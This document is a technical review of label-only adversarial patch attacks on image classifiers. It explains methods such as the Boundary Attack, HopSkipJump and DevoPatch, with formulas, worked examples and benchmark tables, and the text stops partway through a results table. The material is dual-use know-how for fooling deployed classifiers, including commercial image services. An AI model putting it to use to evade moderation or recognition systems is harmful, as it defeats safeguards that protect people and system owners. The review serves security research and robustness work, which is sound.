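# Adversarial patch attacks that use only the predicted label

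## Adversarial patches and models that return only a label

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has replaced, leaving the rest unchanged, so that an image classifier gives a wrong answer. In the best-known demonstration, the attackers had full access to the classifiers and could calculate an effective patch from the classifiers' internal workings. A label-only attacker submits an image and gets back only a label, such as "banana". They have to work out where the patch should go and what it should contain from a series of these labels.

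### Classifiers, patches and masks

An image classifier assigns an image one class from a fixed list. Internally, it computes a score for every class, then returns the class with the highest score, which is how *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier. Much of the research on patches uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes and resize to 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in total).

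Most work on fooling classifiers concerns changes that spread over the whole image and are too faint for a person to notice. A patch attack instead changes only a few pixels, but by any amount, so the patch is usually easy to see. The attack can still succeed because many systems run without anyone looking at each input.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, write the patched image like this:

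attacked image = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

Here x is the victim image, whose classification the attacker wants to change. M is the mask, a grid with the same height and width as the image, with a one at each pixel inside the patch and a zero elsewhere. δ is a second image that supplies the patch's content. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and in a colour image the same mask applies to the red, green and blue values.

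Take a "picture" that is a single row of six grey pixels:

- x = (50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100)
- M = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- δ = (9, 9, 200, 210, 9, 9)

The first term keeps the victim image outside the patch and gives (50, 60, 0, 0, 90, 100). The second keeps δ inside the patch and gives (0, 0, 200, 210, 0, 0). Their sum is (50, 60, 200, 210, 90, 100). The 9s in δ don't appear because the mask multiplies them by zero. The patch area, meaning the share of the image's pixels that the mask covers, is two out of six, or 33%. Real patches can be far smaller. A 20 × 20 square on a 224 × 224 photograph covers 400 pixels, about 0.8%.

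People who build defences use the same formula. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) uses it to define everything a patch attacker may do. The attacker can put any content inside one region but can't change anything outside it.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack has to make the model return a class the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any class other than the true one. With 1,000 classes, 999 of them count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack.

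Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with three plain coloured rectangles, using a search procedure to choose their size, position and colour. In the untargeted case, the rectangles reduced the model's accuracy on 1,000 images from 72.8% to zero while covering 5.41% of the picture on average. In the targeted case, they covered 18.45% and still produced the chosen class for only 25.9% of images. Yang and colleagues argue that a plain rectangle can hide evidence for the true class but cannot add evidence for another. A targeted patch needs content that resembles the target class, at least to the model.

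### What the attacker gets to see

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table and took another photograph, VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. If an attacker is still designing such a sticker and the current draft does not work, how much the next test helps depends on what the model returns.

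With **gradient access**, the attacker has the model itself. In a single calculation, they can find out whether making each pixel of the sticker slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "toaster", and by how much, so they can improve the whole sticker at once. These are usually called "white-box" attacks.

With **score access**, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which include confidences. Suppose the draft sticker lowers the confidence for "banana" from 97% to 80% and raises "toaster" to 5%. The model's answer is still "banana", but the attacker knows the draft is an improvement and can build on it.

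With **label-only access**, a draft sticker that nearly works and one that does nothing both leave the model's answer at "banana", so the attacker learns something only when the label changes.

An attack is "black-box" if the attacker cannot look inside the model, whether the model returns scores or only a label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates these two cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, also has an intermediate category for services that return scores for only the top few classes. Its example of a label-only system is a face-recognition tool that returns "match" or "mismatch".

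Researchers use several terms for these attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) used "decision-based" for attacks that rely solely on the model's final decision. Other researchers write "hard-label", which means the same thing, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. "Label-only" comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which also applied it to systems that return a ranked list of labels without scores. From here on, this report uses "label-only" in place of "decision-based" and "hard-label", and only for attacks that rely on the top label alone.

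Early results suggested that attacks were nearly impractical without the model's confidence scores. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image. With scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries, each consisting of one submitted image and one answer. With only the top label, it took 2.7 million, and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%. Those results are old and do not concern patches. NIST wrote in 2025 that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure does not separate label-only attacks from those that use scores. Label-only attacks matter in practice because some deployed systems withhold scores on purpose, which Liu and colleagues attribute to privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices.

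### From gradients to labels

Patch attacks developed in roughly the order of these access levels. Brown and colleagues worked with gradients. They were not the first to attack a model with a visible object, and they cite earlier work with printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that changed how a model read stop signs. But those attacks were made for one face or one kind of sign. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that works on many images, including images nobody used to make it. So they pasted a draft patch onto random training images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, and used gradients to adjust its pixels until the average log-probability of the target class was as high as they could get it:

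best patch = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with patch p pasted at location l after transformation t, and E is the average over the random choices of x, l and t. "Adversarial Patch" tested the patches on five ImageNet models, using 400 test images for each patch size. In one version of the test, the patch was trained on four models and tried on the fifth. All the trained patches did much better than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster pasted into the scene. The paper proposes that a classifier learns to rely on the most salient item because it must give one label to a photograph with several things in it, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. A printed patch also had some effect on a phone app whose model the researchers could not access, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the frame.

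Gradient-free searches for patches began a year earlier. Yang and colleagues credit Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard, who in 2016 placed plain black rectangles on images by random sampling. The approach became effective in 2020, when Yang and colleagues replaced the plain rectangles with pieces of texture typical of the target class and trained a reinforcement-learning agent to place them, using the model's scores as its reward. Sparse-RS, from the same year, is simpler. It alters the patch at random, queries the model, and keeps the alteration if the scores improve. Croce and colleagues, who developed Sparse-RS, explicitly left label-only attacks aside. Chen and colleagues addressed them with DevoPatch, which shrinks a rectangle cut from a picture of the target class. GRAPHITE, another label-only attack, cuts out an irregular region meant to survive changes of viewpoint. *Attacking Hard-Label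 Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) extends label-only patches beyond classifiers to models that answer in text.

### The label-only patch problem

Chen and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Write f for the function that returns the model's top label, x for the victim image, x′ for the attacked image and t for the class the attacker wants. Then the attacker must

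choose M and δ to minimise ‖x − x′‖₀, subject to f(x′) = t.

Here ‖·‖₀ is the number of pixels that differ between the two images. The attack aims to change as few pixels as possible while the model still returns the target class. For an untargeted attack, the condition becomes f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true class.

Without the minimisation, the problem would be trivial. The attacker could set the mask to one everywhere and let δ be a photograph of a toaster. This would not be an attack, because the model would be correct to return "toaster".

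The attacker can count changed pixels without querying the model, but checking the condition takes a query for each candidate, and the answer is only yes or no. A 224 × 224 image contains about 635 million different upright rectangles where a patch could go, and filling even a 20 × 20 patch means setting 1,200 colour values. Gradients or scores can guide the search through these candidates, but Chen and colleagues point out that labels alone give almost no guidance.

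Some attacks instead fix the patch's size in advance and search for any position and content that works. Sparse-RS does this with its 20 × 20 squares. A weak attack of this kind has a low success rate. An attack that starts from a large patch that already works and then shrinks it can have a perfect success rate and still be weak, if the final patch is large.

### Success rate, patch area and number of queries

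Three measures recur in the literature. The **success rate** is the share of attempts that cause the intended misclassification, normally counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The **patch area** is the percentage of pixels covered, averaged over images. The **number of queries** is also an average, and researchers usually cap the queries allowed per attack. Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both allowed 10,000 for each untargeted attack and 50,000 for each targeted one. Queries cost money and take time, and a long series of similar images may alert the system's owner. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues put the price of a million queries to one commercial image-moderation service at about $2,400.

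An attacker can nearly always improve one of the three measures by giving ground on another. Yang and colleagues' targeted attacks on ResNet50, which used scores, make the exchange easy to see:

| Patches used | Success rate | Patch area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten textured squares, each 2% of the image | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Up to ten textured squares, each 4% of the image | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
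| Up to ten textured squares, each 10% of the image | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |
| Three plain grey rectangles, placed by random sampling | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |

The first three rows are the same method with squares of different sizes. The 10% squares have the highest success rate and need the fewest queries, but they also cover the most area, about twice as much of the picture as the 2% squares. The last row shows that a success rate means little without the area, since the rectangles that achieved 23.2% hid almost three quarters of the image.

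Label-only attacks have the same trade-off, and the success rate may not show it. Chen and colleagues ran their targeted attack with different numbers of candidate patches at once, and it succeeded on every image at every setting. The average patch covered 29.47% of the image after about 739 queries with five candidates, and 22.29% after about 4,125 queries with thirty.

Comparing figures from different papers is even riskier, because papers do not always define success the same way. The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) proposes checking whether a reported success rate required the model to give a wrong answer, the attack to finish within a query budget, and the change to stay below a set size. It illustrates this with two whole-image attacks that use scores, Square and ZO-ADMM. The Square attack has the lower success rate, at 92.2%, but it faced a stricter test because it counted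 only changes below a fixed size, while ZO-ADMM counted changes of any size.

Chen and colleagues average the patch area over successful attacks only, so a method that succeeds only on the easiest images can have a misleadingly small average. They count queries only up to the one that produced the smallest patch, even if the search continued after that. A real attacker can't know that the search won't find a smaller patch, and would probably make more queries than the reported number.

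## Why label-only search begins from an image of the target class

Targeted label-only attacks tend to start from an image of the target class. To make a model label a photograph of a banana "toaster", for example, the attacker starts with a picture of a toaster and makes it more and more like the banana. An attacker who can see the model's scores can instead start from the banana, alter it slightly and keep the changes that raise the score for "toaster". With labels alone, this usually stalls at the first step because the label doesn't show whether a slight change helped.

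### The plateau

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, express how close a targeted attack is to success as a single number:

S(x′) = F_t(x′) − max F_c(x′), taking the maximum over all classes c other than t

F_c(x′) is the model's score for class c on the attacked image x′, and t is the target class. S is positive exactly when the model returns t.

Suppose the model gives the banana photograph 0.70 for "banana", 0.25 for "lemon" and 0.05 for "toaster". Then S = 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65. A small change to some pixels shifts the scores to 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07, so S rises to −0.59. An attacker who can see the scores sees this rise, but one who sees only the label learns only the sign of S, which is negative both times.

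*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) plots the quantity that the attacker wants to reduce for a small neural network. It forms a continuous surface with slopes when computed from scores, but flat steps when computed from labels. The usual way to find a slope without gradients is to nudge the input and measure how much the output changes, but on a flat step a small nudge in any direction leaves the output unchanged. Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, call such a region a plateau and warn that a search can go in the wrong direction there.

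Plateaus are a much bigger problem for targeted attacks, which have to find the border of one particular class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a search would find it by chance. They took 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three collections and picked a random target class for each image. They moved every colour value up or down by the same growing amount, using a pattern of ups and downs taken from a picture of an unrelated class, and checked for the target label at 200 points along this line. The 1,000-class collection was ImageNet, where 0.5% of the lines reached the target class, compared with 3.6% in the collection with 100 classes and 21.5% in the one with 10.

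When Yuan and colleagues took the pattern from a picture of the target class instead, the ImageNet figure rose to 10.1%. About nine in ten lines still missed the target class, because the pattern records only whether each value should go up or down, not how far. A gradual blend from the banana photograph to the toaster picture always reaches the target class because it ends at the toaster picture.

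### What yes-or-no answers can buy

Counting the possible patch locations gives some idea of how much an attacker can hope to learn from labels. A 224 × 224 image contains about 635 million upright rectangles. If exactly one of them were the right place for the patch, 30 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify it, since they can distinguish 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possibilities, but 29 would not.

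Specifying the patch's colours takes far more information. A patch that covers 10% of the image has about 5,018 pixels, each with three 8-bit colour values, for a total of about 120,000 bits. An attacker who needed one particular combination of colours, and had no idea what it was, would need about 120,000 yes-or-no answers to identify it, while the usual budget for a targeted patch attack is 50,000 queries.

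So an attacker can't determine an arbitrary patch, value by value, from yes-or-no answers within the usual query budget. The count doesn't prove that a working patch is hard to find, because an enormous number of patches may work and the attacker needs only one. It also treats each answer as a yes or no. A label that names one of 1,000 classes could carry up to 10 bits, but the targeted attacks described here use only whether the label is the target class.

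Finding the position may still take far more than thirty queries. Thirty answers are enough only if each one rules out half of the remaining rectangles, and the attacker can't ask the model whether the right rectangle lies in the left half of the picture. They can only submit one patched image at a time and see the predicted label. An answer provides a full bit of information only when yes and no are equally likely. If one candidate in 1,000 works, the answer is nearly always no and provides about 0.011 bits on average, so the attacker needs almost 90 queries to gain one bit.

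This suggests that the attacker can take the colours from an existing picture and use the queries for questions whose answers are uncertain.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues found a supply of such questions at the border between two classes. Their Boundary Attack alters the whole image, and they present it as the first effective label-only attack on models of ImageNet scale. It measures the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their colour values. A targeted run goes like this:

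1. **Start.** Take any picture that the model already assigns to the target class.
2. **Step sideways.** Add random noise to the current image, then adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the victim image as before.
3. **Query.** If the model no longer returns the target class, discard the step and draw new noise.
4. **Step inwards.** If the label held, move a small fraction of the way towards the victim image and query again. Keep the result only if the label still holds.
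5. **Repeat** from the second step, adjusting the step lengths, until the inward steps have shrunk to almost nothing.

An untargeted run differs only at the start, where the attacker draws images of random noise until the model mislabels one.

The attacker uses the distance to measure progress in place of the missing score. Calculating it takes no queries, and it falls with every successful inward step. If each inward step covers 1% of the remaining distance, about 230 successful steps cut the distance to a tenth. The attacker can also stop at any time, because every image kept has the target label. Brendel and colleagues write that starting from a large change and reducing it "inverts the logic" of nearly all earlier attacks.

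Brendel and colleagues also give a rule for the length of the sideways steps. Up close, the border between two classes is nearly flat, so a random sideways step from a point on the border keeps the label about half the time. The attack shortens the steps if far fewer than half of them keep the label, and lengthens them if about half or more do. Brendel and colleagues justify the rule by geometry, but a rate of one half also maximizes the information in each yes-or-no answer.

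In one example, the search started from a picture of a dalmatian and the victim image showed a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the model still returned "dalmatian". The changes to the victim image were nearly as faint as those made by attacks with full access to the model. In targeted attacks on the classifier VGG-19, the median squared change was about 1.7 times that of a strong gradient-based attack.

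The drawback was that an untargeted run on ResNet50 took about 1.2 million queries to converge, averaged over 20 images, though far fewer were enough to produce a change too faint to notice. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, without using the confidence scores that the service supplied. Most of those attacks needed larger changes than the attacks on ImageNet models, and some left slightly visible noise.

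### Learning from the failed steps

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that loses the label. HopSkipJump uses those answers too. It first blends the current image with the victim image, and repeatedly halves the range of possible blends until it has an image just on the target side of the border. Then it submits a batch of B slightly altered copies and calculates

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + s·u_b) · u_b

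Each u_b is a random direction of length one, s is a small step size, and φ is +1 if the copy gets the target label and −1 if it doesn't. The average v adds the directions that keep the label and subtracts those that lose it, so it points roughly away from the border and into the target region. The attack steps along v, halving the step until the image keeps the target label, and then blends the result back towards the victim image. Each round should end closer to the victim image.

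This works only at the border. A little further inside the target region, all the copies would keep the label, so v would be an average of random directions and contain no information about where the border is.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two methods on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet50. These are the median distances from the victim image, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1:

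| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 10.95 means a typical colour value is off by about 7 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. HopSkipJump is far more efficient than the Boundary Attack, but its targeted version was still further from the victim image after 20,000 queries than its untargeted version was after 1,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attribute this partly to the starting image, which they chose at random from the target class. An unlucky choice can trap the attack in a poor solution.

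Cheng and colleagues get a graded number out of labels by measuring along straight lines. For any direction θ away from the victim image x, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) = t

where f returns the model's top label. In words, g(θ) is how far the attacker must travel in that direction before the model returns the target class. Turning the direction slightly usually changes g slightly, so g has slopes even though the label doesn't. The attacker can then look for the direction with the smallest g. Each value of g takes several queries to find, but halving is efficient, since ten yes-or-no answers narrow an interval to about a thousandth of its length.

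### Averaging labels over noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the score. They began with an intermediate case, in which the model returns only its top class and that class's score. A search from the banana photograph fails here too, because "toaster" isn't the top class and so its score stays hidden. The attack therefore starts from an image of the target class and alternates two steps. It first moves every colour value as close to the victim image's as it can without losing the target label. It then uses the visible score to raise the model's confidence in the target class, so that the colours can move closer again.

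Ilyas and colleagues used this method against Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for a few labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog". The attack therefore needs to start from an image of the target class whenever the model doesn't return that class's score, even if it returns others.

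When the model returns no scores at all, the same attack runs on a substitute:

Ŝ(x′) = (1/n) · Σ R(x′ + μ·u_i)

Here each u_i is random noise with values between −1 and 1, μ sets the strength of the noise, and n is the number of noisy copies. R is the score for the model's answer on one copy. If the model returns a ranked list of k labels, R is k minus the target class's rank. If the attacker sees only the top label, R has just two possible values. If these are 1 for the target class and 0 for any other class, Ŝ is the share of noisy copies that the model labels as the target class.

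Suppose the model labels 31 of 50 noisy copies of an image "toaster", so Ŝ = 0.62. The attacker alters the image, and the model now labels 34 of 50 noisy copies "toaster", so Ŝ = 0.68. The model labeled the image itself "toaster" both times, but the attacker now knows that the second version keeps that label more reliably when noise is added.

Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of access to InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target classes. Each colour value in the final image had to be within 0.05 of its value in the victim image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

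| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Losing the last score multiplied the number of queries by 54, and the noisy copies account for nearly all of that increase. Both restricted attacks estimate a slope from 50 nearby images. Each image takes one query when a score is visible, but 50 when only the label is, one for each noisy copy, so a single estimate then takes 2,500 queries. Dividing each attack's total queries by its queries per estimate gives about 1,000 estimates in both cases, so the substitute score seems to guide the search about as well as the real one.

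The fall in success from 93.6% to 90% may be due to chance, because a result of 90% on 100 images is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%.

The averaging also depends on the starting image. Ilyas and colleagues set μ to 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Noise that faint changes the label only when the image is already very close to the border. Around the original banana photograph, all 50 copies would be labelled "banana", so Ŝ would be zero and the attacker would not learn which way to change the image.

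### Whole-image attacks in 2025 and 2026

Untargeted attacks mostly no longer start from a picture of another class. Liu and colleagues start from noise whose mix of coarse and fine patterns they derive from the victim image, without any queries. They compared starting points by how far every colour value had to move before ResNet50's label changed. The median was 0.069 for their noise and 0.364 for a picture of another class. With changes of at most 0.05 per colour value, their attack succeeded on 55% of 200 images within 50 queries, 92% within 500 and all of them within 3,000. It also fooled four commercial image-labelling services, with success rates from 75% to 100% and about 20 queries per successful attack.

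Targeted attacks still start from an image of the target class, and recent work tries to make better use of that image. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, argue that methods such as HopSkipJump waste their early queries by carefully mapping the local decision boundary while the search is still far from the victim image and has plenty of room to move. Their method, TEA, makes large moves first and uses the content of the starting image to decide where to make them.

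TEA relies on the idea that classifiers depend heavily on edges, the sharp changes of brightness that outline objects. It runs a standard edge filter over the target-class image and blurs the result, which gives a soft mask E with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. Then it moves the whole picture towards the victim image x, holding back at the edges:

new image = current image + α·(x − current image)·(1 − E)

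Suppose α is 0.5 and, at each of two pixels, the current image has the value 200 and the victim image has 100. The pixel in a smooth area, where E is 0, moves to 150. The pixel on an edge, where E is 0.9, moves only to 195, so the toaster's outline stays while its surfaces fade into the banana photograph.

When such a step loses the target label, TEA tries smaller areas. It picks a square where the current image still differs a lot from the victim image and moves that square towards the victim, changing it less near the sides to avoid creating new edges. After 25 failures in a row, TEA stops and passes the image to CGBA-H, an older method that follows the border between classes. This switch happened after roughly 550 to 600 queries on average.

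Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and four classifiers. On average, TEA needed 251 queries to remove 60% of the distance between the two pictures, compared with 845 for AHA, the next best method. On ResNet50, the median distance after 500 queries was 46.8, versus 64.2 for the best of the four rival methods. The advantage had nearly disappeared by 5,000 queries, when the distance was 18.3 for TEA with its follow-up and 18.4 for AHA.

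Their figures for HopSkipJump look wrong, or at least unrepresentative. They report a median distance of 79.6 on ResNet50 after 20,000 queries, whereas Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported 10.95. The two tests used different images, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The comparisons with AHA and CGBA-H are a better guide to what TEA adds.

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), Xu, Cheng and colleagues return to the distance g(θ) for attackers who can make more queries. They start with the direction from the victim image to a picture of the target class. They then improve this direction using momentum, a standard technique that carries forward part of the earlier movement, and estimate each slope slightly ahead of the current position. In one version, they draw the random directions at a resolution of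 56 × 56, which reduces the number of values to explore from 150,528 to 9,408.

On Swin, a more recent type of ImageNet classifier, that version reduced the average distance in targeted attacks to 34.8 after 2,000 queries, 8.3 after 10,000 and 3.8 after 20,000. HopSkipJump's averages for the same numbers of queries were 51.0, 21.7 and 12.8. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks has narrowed, but after 10,000 queries the same version's average distance in untargeted attacks was 4.0, still about half its targeted figure.

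Yuan and colleagues found that a single pattern from a target-class picture fails to reach the target class nine times in ten. Their attack, GuidedRay, therefore generates many varied patterns from one or more target-class pictures and spends one query on each until one succeeds, and only then starts to reduce the change. It had a higher success rate than five other label-only attacks on all three image collections, at every budget they tested from 500 to 5,000 queries. Most of its advantage came from the opening phase, which fits the view that finding the target class is the main obstacle.

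### What changes when the attack is a patch

A patch attack can keep the target-class start and the rule of never losing the target label, but it can't move toward the victim image the way these methods do. Blending the toaster picture halfway into the banana photograph halves the distance that the Boundary Attack uses. But patch area counts every changed pixel equally, however small the change. Nearly every pixel still differs from the victim image, so the patch area is still close to 100%.

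Pixels inside the patch can change by any amount, so the attacker gains nothing by making the toaster fainter. Whole-image attacks use many of their queries to make pixel changes smaller, for example by moving a colour value from 7 steps away from the original to 2, which is no help in a patch.

Unlike a change spread over the whole image, a patch has a place and a shape, and these change in discrete steps. Narrowing a rectangle 80 pixels high by one column, the smallest possible step, restores 80 pixels of the victim image at once. HopSkipJump's average over random directions has no direct counterpart for a choice such as "further left and a little narrower". TEA comes closest, since it selects which parts of the target-class picture to keep, but it keeps edges all over the image, while a patch attack has to remove every edge outside one region.

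Label-only patch attacks therefore need their own measure of progress. DevoPatch uses the patch area instead of the distance from the original image. Other attacks still average over labels, but without relying on faint noise. GRAPHITE averages over random changes of viewpoint and lighting, and attacks that build a universal patch average over images, measuring the share whose label changes.

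## Shrinking a rectangle cut from a target-class image

DevoPatch cuts its patch from a photograph of the target class and uses its queries only to choose which rectangle of that photograph to lay over the victim image. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the classifier predicted the target class every time. The patches covered about a quarter of the image on average, or as little as a tenth when any wrong class counted as a success.

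### A window onto another picture

DevoPatch uses the standard formula for a patched image, but the patch's content comes from x_t, a photograph that the model already assigns to the target class:

attacked image = (1 − M)·x + M·x_t

The result looks like the banana photograph with a rectangular window cut in it and the toaster photograph behind it. Four whole numbers describe the window: its top row, left column, bottom row and right column. For example, the window (60, 70, 150, 160) is 90 pixels high and 90 wide, so it covers 8,100 pixels, or 16% of a 224 × 224 image.

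This makes the search far smaller, since the attack has to choose only a window and no colours.

Moving the window doesn't move the photograph behind it. If the toaster is on the left of its photograph, DevoPatch can show it only on the left of the victim image. To move the toaster over the banana, DevoPatch would need at least two more numbers to specify how far to shift the photograph.

In an untargeted attack, the photograph behind the window comes from a randomly chosen wrong class.

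### Ranking the windows

DevoPatch gives each window a score, called its fitness, and lower is better:

fitness = number of changed pixels, if the model returns the target class
fitness = ∞, if it returns anything else

Among windows that work, the smallest is the best. Windows that don't work all score infinity, however close they came.

Chen and colleagues also tried measuring the change by how much the colours differ from the victim image's, instead of by how many pixels differ. On the classifier ResNet-152, the average targeted patch grew from 23.78% of the image to 24.64% when they added up the colour differences, and to 25.77% when they used the square root of the summed squares. They suggest that these measures draw the window towards places where the two photographs already look alike, where the search then gets stuck.

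### The starting windows

DevoPatch keeps a set of candidate windows, ten in the main experiments. It draws each initial window at random, using a setting called the initialisation rate to limit how far the window's edges can be from the edges of the image. At 0.35, the value Chen and colleagues chose, the top and bottom edges fall within the first and last 78 rows, and the left and right edges within the first and last 78 columns. These initial windows cover about 42% of the image on average, and all include its centre.

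DevoPatch submits each starting window to the model and keeps it only if the model returns the target class. Otherwise it draws another. After a dozen failures, it uses a window that covers all but about one row and one column of the image. The attacked image is then nearly identical to the toaster photograph, which the model already labels "toaster". Filling all ten places should therefore take about 130 queries at most.

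The starting windows need to differ because the later steps depend on their differences. With an initialisation rate of 0.05, all ten windows cover roughly 90% of the image and their edges differ by at most about ten pixels. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.35 reduced the average patch size from 12.69% to 10.00% in untargeted attacks and from 26.55% to 23.78% in targeted ones, with little change in the number of queries. A rate of 0.40 brought no clear further gain.

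### One step of the search

DevoPatch is a form of differential evolution, a search method that makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. Each step goes like this:

1. Take the best candidate, which is the smallest window that works.
2. Pick two of the other candidates at random, subtract the coordinates of one from those of the other, and add the result to the best candidate's coordinates.
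3. Add −1, 0 or 1 to each of the four coordinates at random.
4. Correct the coordinates if the window now extends beyond the image or its corners have swapped places.
5. Submit the attacked image to the model. If the new window's fitness is lower than that of the worst candidate, replace the worst candidate with it.

Suppose the best candidate is the 90 × 90 window from before:

| | Top | Left | Bottom | Right |
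|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 60 | 70 | 150 | 160 |
| Difference between two others | −3 | +2 | +3 | −3 |
| Random noise | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| New window | 58 | 72 | 152 | 157 |

The new window is 94 pixels high and 85 wide. It is taller and narrower than the old one, and its area is 7,990 pixels instead of 8,100.

Suppose also that the worst of the ten candidates covers 8,600 pixels. If the model returns "toaster", the new window replaces that candidate. The new window is also smaller than the best candidate, so the next step will start from it. If the model returns "banana", the new window's fitness is infinity, so DevoPatch discards it. The same happens if the model returns a third class such as "lemon", although an untargeted attack would count "lemon" as a success.

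A new window doesn't have to be smaller than the best candidate to be kept. One that covered 8,330 pixels and kept the label "toaster" would also replace the 8,600-pixel window. The next step would still start from the 8,100-pixel window, but the new one could be used in later differences.

Early in the search, the candidates' edges can be dozens of pixels apart, so a step based on their difference can move an edge a long way. As the candidates become more alike, the steps shrink to a pixel or two. Chen and colleagues multiply the difference by a whole-number mutation rate. Late in the search the differences are often just 1, so a rate of 0.5 could give a step that rounds to zero.

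In tests, the standard versions of steps 2 and 3 from ordinary differential evolution also succeeded every time, but they converged more slowly and ended with larger patches.

### Why the search stops improving

The default search has usually found its smallest patch after about 1,000 queries, although it is allowed 10,000 or 50,000. This is probably because the replacement rules let copies of the best window replace worse ones, so all ten candidates can end up identical. The difference between any two is then zero, and only the random noise can change the window.

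The noise has 81 possible patterns, and about half of them shrink the window. After a few hundred more queries, the attack will have tried nearly all 81. If none of the smaller windows keeps the target label, the attack is stuck, even if a much smaller window elsewhere in the picture would work.

More candidates or a higher mutation rate should delay this, and both did produce smaller patches on ResNet-152. These are averages:

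| Candidates | Initialisation rate | Mutation rate | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted area | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 16.48% | 769 | 29.47% | 739 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 12.16% | 1,327 | 25.45% | 1,317 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 9.36% | 2,620 | 22.81% | 2,678 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 1 | 8.08% | 4,164 | 22.29% | 4,125 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
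| 10 | 0.35 | 2 | 7.75% | 6,488 | 21.50% | 6,205 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4 | 6.91% | 7,083 | 21.22% | 6,909 |

Chen and colleagues chose ten candidates and a mutation rate of 1 for their main experiments to save queries. An attacker who can make more queries could use a mutation rate of 4, which makes the average untargeted patch almost a third smaller but takes about five times as many queries.

Targeted attacks gain much less from the same change, which shrinks their average patch by only about a tenth. Nearly all of that reduction comes from raising the rate from 1 to 2. With random target-class photographs, the smallest rectangle that works may cover about a fifth of the image on average, however long the search runs. Chen and colleagues didn't report combining thirty candidates with a high mutation rate, a test that might show whether the area can go lower.

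### Results on three kinds of classifier

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, that the models classified correctly. They paired each victim image with a random photograph from another class and attacked three models. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbouring areas of the image. ViT-B, a vision transformer, and Mixer-B, which uses simpler layers, both start by dividing the image into separate squares of 16 × 16 pixels.

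| Model | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted area | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| ViT-B | 13.84% | 1,314 | 25.99% | 1,257 |
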